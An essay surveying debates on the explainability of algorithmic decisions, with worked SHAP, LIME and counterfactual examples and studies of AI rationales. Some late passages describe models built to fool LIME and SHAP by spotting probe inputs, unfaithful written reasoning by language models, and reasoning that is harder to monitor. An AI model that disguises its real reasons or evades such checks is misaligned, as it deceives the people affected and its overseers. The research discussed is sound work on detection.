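Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One argument for a higher standard is that people and machines fail differently. In an example Buijsman uses, Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. No driving examiner would think to test a human learner for that mistake. People have long experience of human error and have built institutions around it, with rest breaks for lorry drivers and rules against judges hearing their relatives' cases. A faulty model also harms everyone it scores, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only her own applicants. The argument assumes that a decision-maker should be more open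 to inspection when its mistakes are harder to foresee and spread further, and that trained models make such mistakes. The need for inspection shrinks as mistakes become rarer, but not as fast as the error rate alone would suggest, because one remaining fault can affect thousands of people.

The charge of a double standard compares the inside of a model with the inside of a human head. A second reply, which holds even if machines don't make strange mistakes, is that asking people for reasons never depended much on seeing inside their heads. When a loan officer says she refused an application because of a missed payment, she commits herself to a rule, even if she made up the reason afterwards. If she approves the next applicant, who has also missed a payment, her manager can ask what the difference was. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, cite the philosopher Uwe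 Peters, who notes that people tend to assume that those who give reasons will regulate themselves accordingly, and that this assumption is often warranted. A plausible reason attached to a program's output carries no such commitment unless the developer has built the program to act on that reason.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, proposes an approach that both camps could accept. It would hold public agencies to the standard that already applies to human decisions, whether or not they use AI. An agency would have to explain its rationale in ordinary language, tell the applicant how to complain or appeal, and take full responsibility for the decision. The article treats a demand for mathematical transparency as beside the point. This approach leaves the choice of tools open, but it may rule some out, because an agency that doesn't know why its system refused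 an applicant can't honestly state its rationale unless an official has reached the decision independently.

### Reasons for the person using the system

Most arguments for explanation concern the person affected, but Lim and colleagues start with the doctor. They argue that a doctor who can see why a system made a recommendation can weigh its reasons and decide whether to change her own judgement. She gains knowledge and skill from this, which should lead to better care for her patients. When she disagrees with the system, she needs to know whether it has detected something she missed or failed to account for something she knows, and she cannot learn this from its overall accuracy.

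In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment and the system recommends another. She sees that it gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into this, and finds a genetic link to a disease she had not considered. She changes her mind and will remember the link next time. If the system is opaque, she must either keep to her own plan, knowing that the system is right more often than she is, or give a treatment she believes is wrong without knowing why it might be right. Lim and colleagues think she loses some integrity if she takes the second option, because she acts against her own judgement. They do not claim that this outweighs every gain in accuracy.

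How much explanations can improve accuracy depends on how good the system already is. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the system 95 percent, and that their errors are independent. Then only the system is right in 19 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and only the doctor is right in 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80). If she always defers, she will be right 95 percent of the time. Good explanations could add at most the 4 percent of cases in which only she was right, and only if they never led her to reject a correct recommendation. If the system's accuracy rises to 99 percent, explanations could add at most 0.8 percent of cases. As a way to get more decisions right, explanations therefore matter less as systems improve.

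But this calculation assumes that the doctor defers consistently, and people don't. Buijsman collects experiments in which people relied on a system too little or too much. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answer of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When the system disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases, although the system was much better at the task. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. A hospital that buys a more accurate system may therefore make less accurate decisions.

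It is less certain that explanations would prevent this. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that explained its answers to some of them but not to others. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when the experimenter made it less accurate. In other studies, people saw which inputs had most affected an output, but their decisions improved little or not at all. Buijsman takes these findings as evidence that current explanations do not produce understanding, which leaves open whether real understanding would help. He also concedes that if an opaque system gives better results in actual use, despite people's bad habits, nobody can object to it because of its results.

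### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) question whether doctors and patients need to know how a system reached its output. They distinguish an explanation, which says how someone came to a decision, from a justification, which says why the decision is correct. In an example from Lim and colleagues, dislike is an employee's only reason for reporting a colleague who stole office supplies, so it explains the report, but the theft justifies it.

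An accurate account of how a machine reached its recommendation may also fail to justify it. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a cancer patient, Hal, for whom an AI system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because he plays badminton. Badminton might be a proxy for something relevant, or the link might be an accident of the training data. Hal can't tell which, so even a perfectly accurate report of the calculation doesn't help him decide. He would learn more from an argument about his likely survival, the side effects and what he cares about. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose adding a second AI to produce such an argument for each recommendation. The argument need not resemble the first system's calculation.

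Supporters of having AI systems give an argument for each recommendation say the argument does everything transparency was supposed to do. It helps doctors notice what they overlooked and gives patients something to dispute. If the recommendation is wrong, the argument for it will probably contain a false statement or a bad inference that an expert can spot.

Lim and colleagues doubt that people are good enough at spotting them. They compare the second AI to a brilliant rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. A sensible patient would ignore him, because he would have argued just as well for the opposite treatment. A better language model would make the problem worse. If developers could build a second system that defended only good recommendations, that system would have to be able to tell good ones from bad, and Lim and colleagues ask why the hospital would not then let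 it make the recommendations.

Justification also works better for some complaints than for others. Hal wants to know whether palliative care is right for him, and he can learn that from a sound argument, whatever the first system did. But if a manager dismisses a woman because she is pregnant and later finds that she was often late, her lateness might justify a dismissal, yet her complaint is about the reason the manager acted on. A lender could have the same problem if its second system gave every refused applicant a respectable reason while the first applied a stricter cut-off to one ethnic group. Each letter would look fine by itself. Supporters of justification reply that regularly comparing the letters would expose the inconsistency, and they are right that even an interpretable model would need such checks. Still, the justification given to one applicant does not show that the lender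 treated her fairly.

### Planning ahead and answering back

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that does not depend on doctors or lenders making better decisions. She said in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people are owed explanations when AI makes decisions that affect their lives. In its introduction to the interview, the institute notes that people given little or no reason for a refusal have no basis for objecting.

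Her 2022 paper grounds the right in what she calls informed self-advocacy. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People have a serious interest in being able to look after their own interests within the institutions that govern their lives.
2. To do so, they must be able to find out the rules in advance and plan around them, and to hold someone to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness.
3. They can do neither without some explanation of how the institution decides.
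4. Institutions that make high-stakes decisions therefore owe them one.

High accuracy weakens one half of premise 2, the interest in correcting errors, but not the other, the interest in planning. If a lender hardly ever makes a mistake, few applicants will need an explanation to correct one. But even if the lender were never wrong, an applicant it refused would still need to know whether to pay off a credit card, wait a year or give up on buying a house. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend a comparable right against businesses, based on trust. They object to treating a customer's consent as a single completed transaction, especially when a firm later uses the data for another purpose.

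Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that a general right to an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what its supporters want. If a lender publishes its criteria and corrects errors quickly, an explanation may add nothing. If its model is a large neural network, perhaps nobody can explain its decisions. A regulator who compares thousands of outcomes will also detect discrimination more reliably than an applicant reading the explanation of her own decision. They also think it arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other policies based on social science. A government may use a statistical model to set a tax or a speed limit without explaining the model to everyone affected.

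A related objection is that a right to an explanation would demand more than the word "explanation" suggests. Applicants want to know which factor made the difference, in terms they recognise and connected to something they can act on, and not every true statement about the calculation tells them that. A model with thousands of interacting inputs may contain no such factor. In that case it might be better to judge the system by its results and find other ways to protect applicants.

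These objections are strongest against a right to see inside the model. They are weaker against a requirement that the institution be able to give reasons, since an institution that can't do so could choose a model that would let it. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a particular decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because nobody would discover them without an explanation. Their rarity also may not matter much, since defendants have a right of appeal even though most never need it.

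Some writers, including Buijsman in earlier work, have supported a less demanding substitute, in which the institution publishes what its system is meant to achieve, how the developers made that goal measurable, and how well the system performs. People could then object that a benefits system has the wrong aim or fails too many disabled claimants. Buijsman now stresses the limits of this approach, because a claimant may accept the system as a whole and still believe that it got her case wrong, and the published figures will not help her show it.

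### Power over people

Seth Lazar, a political philosopher, asks what entitles anyone to make these decisions. He starts from the claim that AI systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones. In a democracy, good results alone do not make power legitimate. The right body must exercise it through a proper procedure, and the people subject to it must be able to tell whether this is happening, which they can't do without an explanation. A benevolent dictator who always chose the best policy would fail this test, and so would an agency whose system made the best possible decision about every claimant but which could not be called on to explain those decisions.

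Accuracy does not weaken this argument, but the argument applies to fewer systems than the other arguments do. A model that predicts river levels has no power over anyone. Nor does a program that reads a patient's scan, as long as the patient is free to ignore the result or go elsewhere. The argument applies in full to courts, tax authorities and benefits agencies, which can impose decisions on people who have no alternative. Private companies fall in between. A borrower refused by one of 20 lenders can try the other 19, which limits the power of each. If all 20 use the same model, she cannot avoid it by going to another lender, and the developer has a kind of authority over her that nobody gave it. The job applicants rejected ten times by a single vendor's algorithms were in much the same position.

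Vredenburgh and Lazar also have different audiences in mind for the explanation. Vredenburgh's applicant needs to know about her own case, while Lazar's citizens need to know what the state is doing with its power. The explanation Lazar calls for may be addressed to a parliament or the press, and may concern the system's purpose and design more than any single output. The published information that Buijsman finds inadequate for an individual claimant could meet much of this need.

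### Respect for the person judged

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), goes further and objects to some AI decisions even if they are correct, unbiased and fully explained. Her main examples are a judge sentencing a defendant and a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment. She argues that the duties they already have to that person include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as human beings. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person who understands what is at stake to make it and take it on as their own. A machine can't do this, she says, because it shares none of our vulnerability and can't take moral responsibility, and a person who merely passes on its output hasn't done it either.

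Susienka adds that a statistical prediction is about people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, while the defendant is entitled to a judgement about himself. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because judges and doctors also reason from earlier cases, and a system with more facts about a defendant may treat him more individually than a judge who has ten minutes for his file. The stronger point is that a person should answer to him for the decision. A prisoner facing life in prison can reasonably want the person who sent him there to have thought about what that means, whatever method produced the sentence.

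If that is correct, opacity is not the real problem. A judge who read out the result of a simple points table that everyone in court could follow would show the defendant no more respect than one who read out a neural network's result. The argument supports a right to a human decision in some cases. Susienka wants such a right, with public debate to determine which cases it covers. The argument has little bearing on how transparent a system should be if a judge only consults it.

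Leaving decisions to humans can also lead to more errors. In the earlier benefits example, keeping the caseworkers instead of using the more accurate system would mean 3,000 more wrongful refusals. Some of the people refused might think that having a human decide does not justify those extra errors. The argument for having a human decide is most persuasive when the decision condemns or punishes someone, because the decision-maker's attitude is then part of what happens to that person. It is weaker for a scan, where most patients mainly want to know whether they have cancer.

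### What people say they want

Public opinion can show whether people value what philosophers are defending, but it can't settle whether anyone has a right to an explanation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted AI to be interpretable in a wide range of uses, regardless of how accurate it was or whether it made the decision or only advised. They thought interpretability was more important when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, high stakes and scarcity also made them more likely to choose accuracy.

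People say explanations matter, especially in serious cases, but the same people would give them up for fewer mistakes. A survey that asks only whether explanations matter will miss this trade-off, which makes it harder to cite public demand for explanation as a reason to accept a less accurate system.

People's quick answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what they would think after reflection. To give people more time, van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, convened two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, in which greater explainability came with lower accuracy, in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send on a rehabilitation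 programme. They preferred accuracy in the two medical settings but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for job applicants and offenders.

Jurors who favoured explanation said it would let people learn how to improve their prospects, which is close to Vredenburgh's point about planning, and would help others find and correct bias. A stroke patient has little to plan and shares the hospital's aim of getting the diagnosis right, whereas a rejected job applicant wants something the employer has refused to give. Thirty-six jurors are too few to measure national opinion reliably, but their votes suggest that London's argument is more convincing in medicine, where he made it, than in hiring or criminal justice.

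### Changing the AI's job

Buijsman thinks that a system's role in the decision matters more than whether people can understand the system. Problems arise when its output is nearly the final decision, such as "refuse this claim" or "this patient has sepsis", because a person can then do little except accept or reject it. If the AI plays a different role, a person may be able to explain the decision completely without mentioning the AI.

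He gives three examples. Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty, and leaves the diagnosis to her. She can then justify her diagnosis with the test results, which other doctors know how to read. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either raised a concern, the patient could go on to further examination. This saved radiologists' time and improved cancer detection. The third example is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. Employees assess the rest without AI assistance and pay many of them.

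The insurer's arrangement treats the two kinds of error differently. The machine can wrongly pay a claim, which costs the company money, but only a person can refuse one, and that person can give the claimant reasons. A lender could do the same by letting software approve loans and having staff decide the rest. This would be fairer to applicants than full automation, but it would save less because the doubtful cases take staff the longest.

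Buijsman's solution meets many of the objections to opaque AI while keeping some of its benefits, but the AI still influences decisions. A doctor who orders only the tests the system suggests may never discover a disease the system missed. An insurance employee may be more suspicious of the claims on her desk because she knows the system did not pay them. The claimants have also waited longer for their money and cannot find out why. If the system sends people from one neighbourhood to the slow queue more often than others, the reasons she gives for her decisions won't show this.

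## Do explanations give a system's real reasons?

A lender whose model is opaque can still send each refused applicant a list of reasons. The list comes from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually produced the output. An applicant who reads that her income counted against her can't tell how faithful the explanation is, and often the lender can't either. It is easiest to see what these methods do by trying them on a model simple enough to check by hand.

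Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who scores 10 or more:

score = 0.4 × income in thousands − 3 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 12 − 3 = 9, so the lender refuses her.

### Shapley values

SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a prize among players who won it together. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the prize is the gap between her score and an average applicant's. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and 0.5 missed payments, the average score is 16 − 1.5 = 14.5, and the gap is 5.5 points.

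To find how much of the gap is due to income, the method starts with the average applicant, swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time, and notes how far the score moves when her income goes in. That can depend on which facts went in earlier, so the formula averages over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the contribution of fact j, and n is the number of facts. The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty set. v(S) is the score with the applicant's own values for the facts in S and average values for the rest, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n facts in which exactly the facts in S come before j. With two facts, the calculation needs only four scores.

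| Facts taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.5 |
| Income only | 10.5 |
| Missed payments only | 13 |
| Both | 9 |

Her income lowers the score by 4 whether it goes in first (14.5 to 10.5) or second (13 to 9). Each order has a weight of one half, so income contributes −4. The same steps give −1.5 for missed payments, and the two contributions add up to the whole gap of −5.5. In practice, SHAP averages over a sample of real applicants instead of using one average applicant, but the result is the same for a weighted sum like this.

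The result depends on who is in the sample. If the lender compares her with a typical successful applicant, who might have an income of 32 and no missed payments, the contributions become −0.8 for income and −3 for the missed payment. The main reason for the refusal changes from income to the missed payment, although the applicant and the model are the same.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the input for the decision to change. A program finds one by searching for the applicant most like the real one whom the model would approve:

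minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 10

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is an imaginary one, f is the scoring formula, and d measures how different the two applicants are. One obvious answer is an income of 32.5 with one missed payment, which would give her a score of exactly 10. The other is her present income with no missed payment, which would give her a score of 12.

Both answers are correct, and which one the program reports depends on how the developer defines the distance d. Incomes and missed payments have different units, so the developer has to decide how big a change in one equals a given change in the other. If 10,000 of income and one missed payment each count as one unit, the first answer is at a distance of 0.25 and the second at a distance of 1, so the program reports the income. If the developer thinks incomes are hard to change and makes 2,000 count as one unit, the first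 distance rises to 1.25 and the program reports the missed payment.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around one case. For the refused applicant, it would work as follows:

1. Generate several thousand artificial applicants by making random changes to her income and missed payments.
2. Run each of them through the lender's model and record the score.
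3. Give more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble her.
4. Find the weighted sum that best matches those scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the artificial applicants z, π(z) is larger for those closer to the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. The penalty stops LIME from explaining one incomprehensible model with another.

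On the loan model, LIME should recover weights very close to 0.4 and −3, since the model is already a weighted sum. With other models, the result depends heavily on how close the artificial applicants are to the real one. Suppose a model adds 4 points for anyone who earns more than 32 and doesn't otherwise use income. If LIME concentrates on artificial applicants who earn between 29 and 31, it will show that income has no effect, but if it includes those who earn between 20 and 40, it will show a substantial effect.

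A lender that used all three methods on this applicant would get three explanations for one refusal. Compared with the average applicant, her income counted against her more than twice as much as her missed payment. LIME gives a missed payment much more weight than an extra thousand of income. According to the counterfactual, she was 2,500 short. The explanations differ because they answer different questions, and all of them are true of the formula. But the lender chooses which one goes in the letter, and the applicant won't know what the others would have been.

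### When the model is complex

The explanations so far are accurate because each fact in the loan model has a separate effect. In many trained models, the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose the lender's model deducts a further 2 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and an income below 35. The refused applicant now scores 7, while someone who earns 40 and has never missed a payment scores 16. Compared with that person, her Shapley values are −5 for income and −4 for the missed payment, because the formula splits the extra penalty equally between the two. Yet raising her income to 40 would gain her 6 points, and removing the missed payment would gain her 5. The Shapley values correctly divide the 9-point gap, but they do not predict how much her score would rise if she changed only one fact.

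*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a model that predicts heart disease. In a plot of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model treats ageing as a risk, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers increased the patient's age and changed nothing else. They suggest that the contributions of other facts, such as chest pain during exercise, also shift with age, which a plot of the values for age doesn't show.

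SHAP does not have this problem with an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input. Günther and colleagues note that each SHAP value then depends only on its own input and exactly matches that input's effect on the prediction. However, a person could read an additive model without SHAP.

Counterfactuals on complex models can also mislead. In the researchers' main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her salary to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt her application, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and better paid. She might also assume the bank would give similar people similar advice.

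All of this would be true of a model with a simple boundary between approvals and refusals, but it need not be true of a random forest, a common type of model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its boundary can be so jagged that an applicant who improves enough to be approved would be refused again after improving a little more. The researchers illustrate this with a boundary where working more hours than the counterfactual suggests brings the refusal back. They also prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it fails both when the suggested solution changes slightly and when the starting point does. The bank's statement is useless as advice, even though the model would have approved someone with exactly those figures.

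Their remedy is a card that accompanies the explanation and states how far it can be trusted. In an example based on German credit data, the card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The card says this will work as long as she keeps at least that much in the account and does not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed. It also says that her housing makes no difference but a change of job might. For a complex model, the card may instead show that the explanation supports no useful conclusion, so the lender at least knows not to send it.

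The loan example uses a single decision tree, whose conditions for approval are fairly easy to read off. This should be harder for a large model. The cards also rely on the provider, who has access to the model, to work out the limits and report them honestly.

A dishonest provider could manipulate explanations to hide how its system makes decisions. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020, in work cited by Günther and colleagues, how to fool both LIME and SHAP. These methods probe a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. A lender could therefore build a model that detects artificial cases and scores them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The explanation would describe a rule the lender never applies to anyone. In 2021, the same group trained models whose counterfactual explanations changed drastically with a tiny change in the input, and in 2025 Hwang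 and colleagues described further ways to manipulate SHAP. An auditor who receives only the explanations has little protection against such manipulation.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018) concluded in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes settings instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the original model computed would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If an explanation matches the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

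This applies best to explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A counterfactual about one applicant is either true or false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But a true counterfactual can still leave out what the applicant most needs to know, as the bank's advice shows.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while being wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used only age and criminal record could produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. If the formula had been published, people could have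 checked whether it used race. In the same way, an explanation could wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use race when it does.

Rudin found that three if-then rules about a defendant's age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A simple model is also easier to use correctly. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of assessments will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing, which they could see at once in a three-rule model.

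She says courts don't use the simple version because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

### How much accuracy is at stake

London's argument for opaque medical AI assumed that the opaque system sometimes performs better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that on structured data, where each input is a meaningful fact such as income or age, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Interpretability can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

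Older evidence supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, then more than 15 years old, in which simple models often achieved over 90 percent of the predictive power of more complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter to a hospital, and both kinds of model have improved since.

Much of the recent work concerns additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. A lender can check the income curve for anything strange, such as a drop at 60,000. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability.

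*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, is less encouraging. It ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The best neural network scored 1,569, while an Explainable Boosting Machine, a well-known additive model, scored 1,292. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 277 points means that the stronger model should win about 83 percent of comparisons, but it doesn't show by how much. The benchmark also estimates how much error a user could avoid by switching to the best model for each dataset. The average was 14.4 percent for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the neural network. A reduction of 14.4 percent would lower an error rate of 10 percent to about 8.6 percent. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that is about 1,400 fewer wrong decisions, a small share of the total but still significant.

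The performance gap between interpretable and opaque models may narrow. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its developers' tests, it beat other interpretable models on nearly every dataset, matched opaque models on several, and fell somewhat short of the best opaque models on others. For the comparison with other recent networks, the developers used figures from separate papers with different training procedures.

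A lender also can't choose a model from average results. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, but compared them only with one another, so the study doesn't measure what a lender would lose by giving up an opaque model. Additive models and short learned formulas were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, as in approving or refusing a loan, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would do best. The lender therefore has to test several interpretable models on its own data, alongside the best opaque model it can find, to learn how many more mistakes an interpretable model would make.

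Models described as "interpretable" also vary widely in how easy they are to understand. A person can memorise three rules but can't keep 100 curves in mind at once, even if each is easy to read. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items at a time. Billa and colleagues, who had to compare very different kinds of model, decided that there was no objective way to rank them by interpretability. A lender that replaces a neural network with a large additive model makes every part of the calculation open to inspection, which helps an auditor but may not help an applicant much.

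### False understanding or useful approximation

The case for opaque models is stronger for medical scans and genetic data, which have thousands or millions of inputs that mean little individually. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 *Science* paper, Babic, Gerke and colleagues were more willing to accept opaque models in these areas, but they agreed with her about post-hoc explanations. They advised regulators to rely on clinical trials and not to require explanations.

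They argued that an explanation of this kind gives doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know why the system reached its output. The reasons it gives may have no causal connection to the prediction. It may also be unstable, so that changing a few pixels of a scan produces a different and perhaps contradictory explanation. It can also mislead people investigating a failure. Modern systems often chain together several opaque components, so an investigator would have to combine partial explanations, each only approximately right.

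Babic and colleagues made an exception for decisions about who gets something scarce. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to choose among patients, they thought it should use an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for a machine are entitled to know the rules in advance. When a system classifies a patient's heart rhythm, the patient mostly needs it to be right.

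Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025; published in the Hastings Center Report in 2026) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's calculation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how a system's output would change if the patient's blood pressure were higher has some understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its weights. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people make such predictions, and evidence that highlighted images helped radiologists decide when to overrule a system.

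Their comparison with science is only partly convincing. An engineer who ignores air resistance knows roughly when this is safe because others have measured the error, but a doctor looking at a SHAP plot usually has no such estimate. In the heart disease example, her functional understanding of how age affects the prediction would have been backwards. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report that in one study, explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models, whose outputs were meaningless. The defence works much better for explanations with stated limits, which the cards are supposed to provide.

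Hatherley and colleagues also accuse critics of a double standard, since the reasons human experts give are often inaccurate too. But they concede in a footnote that an insincere reason is a poor guide to action. If a manager says he is turning down a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own role, finding the money won't change his mind.

The value of an approximate explanation depends on how it is used. An engineer looking for faults can treat it as a clue and test it, and little is lost if it is wrong. But a lender that tells an applicant "we refused you because of your income" is making a claim about a particular decision. If the explanation doesn't match the system's real reasons, that claim is false, even if the method helps people on average.

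### Reasons written by language models

Language models can produce explanations without a second program. They can write reasons in fluent English after giving an answer, and newer ones often write pages of working before it. This looks more like a person's reasoning than a list of SHAP values does.

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning written before an answer can influence it. But the network selects each piece through a calculation that uses its weights, and nothing guarantees that the text will describe that calculation. A model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode but give her income as the reason. In 2023 tests, Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning did not always affect the answer that followed it.

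One way to test a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to systems that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. For example, if the stated reason for rejecting a patient was that her cancer was not at stage IV, a language model would edit her record so that it was, and the system would run again. A second model discarded edits that were unrealistic or introduced new grounds for rejection. If the stated reasons were the ones that mattered, the system should have accepted the patient in every remaining case.

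Among the systems that made the decision in ordinary language, the best changed its decision in 65 percent of cases and the worst in only 26.6 percent. A system that used GPT-5 and reasoned step by step did so in 59.5 percent of cases, slightly fewer than the same design with the older GPT-4.1. Asking one of the systems to list everything that would have to change raised its rate from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

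The test itself probably caused some of these failures. A clinician checked a sample of the edited records and found about 80 percent valid. But even if every faulty edit had left a rejection in place, the best system's figure would rise only to about 81 percent (65 ÷ 80) and the worst system's to about 33 percent. A rejection can also stand because the patient failed another requirement the system hadn't mentioned, in which case the stated reason was real but incomplete. For a patient who waits months to meet the one condition she was told about, an incomplete reason is hardly better than a false one.

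The patient records were synthetic, and the test covered only rejections, so it can't show whether the reasons for acceptances were any more faithful. The test shows that a system can be fairly accurate and still misstate the reasons for its decisions. With GPT-4.1, the system that changed its decision in 48.9 percent of cases agreed with the reference answers about 88 percent of the time, although its instructions may have differed between the accuracy test and this one.

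The systems were also inconsistent. The researchers gave them explicit rules for handling missing information, such as what to assume when a record doesn't mention a test. Even when a program selected the relevant rule for each condition and a language model filled in the missing values, the systems reached the required decision in only 71 to 81 percent of cases. Two patients with the same facts could therefore get different decisions, each with a plausible explanation.

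In the researchers' alternative, VERDICT, the language model only translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then makes the decision and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. The solver derives the reasons from the same logic as the decision, so they are guaranteed to reflect how it reached that decision from the translated statements.

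VERDICT was still at least as accurate as every other system the researchers compared it with, on both sets of patients. The remaining risk is that the language model makes mistakes in the translation. On one benchmark, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer for 59 of 363 patients, and the researchers traced 10 of these disagreements to the language model misreading a requirement. More than half of the 59 came from assumptions about missing information. VERDICT lists these assumptions so that a doctor can change them.

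A benefits agency might be able to use this approach, since a claimant's entitlement depends on written rules. It is much less useful to a lender trying to predict who will repay, because there are no written rules to translate. If the lender made some up, the solver would apply them perfectly, but the rules might still be poor predictors of repayment.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is less faithful, but an organisation that plans to rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad decisions or explain them later can't assume that more capable models will make this easier.

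### Looking inside the network

If what a model writes is unreliable evidence of what it computes, researchers can try to examine the computation directly. They run the model on many inputs, record the activity inside the network, and look for patterns that appear when the input involves a particular concept, such as a disease or a person's sex. The model may represent a concept without using it, so they then suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the output changes. If it does, the pattern played some part in producing that output.

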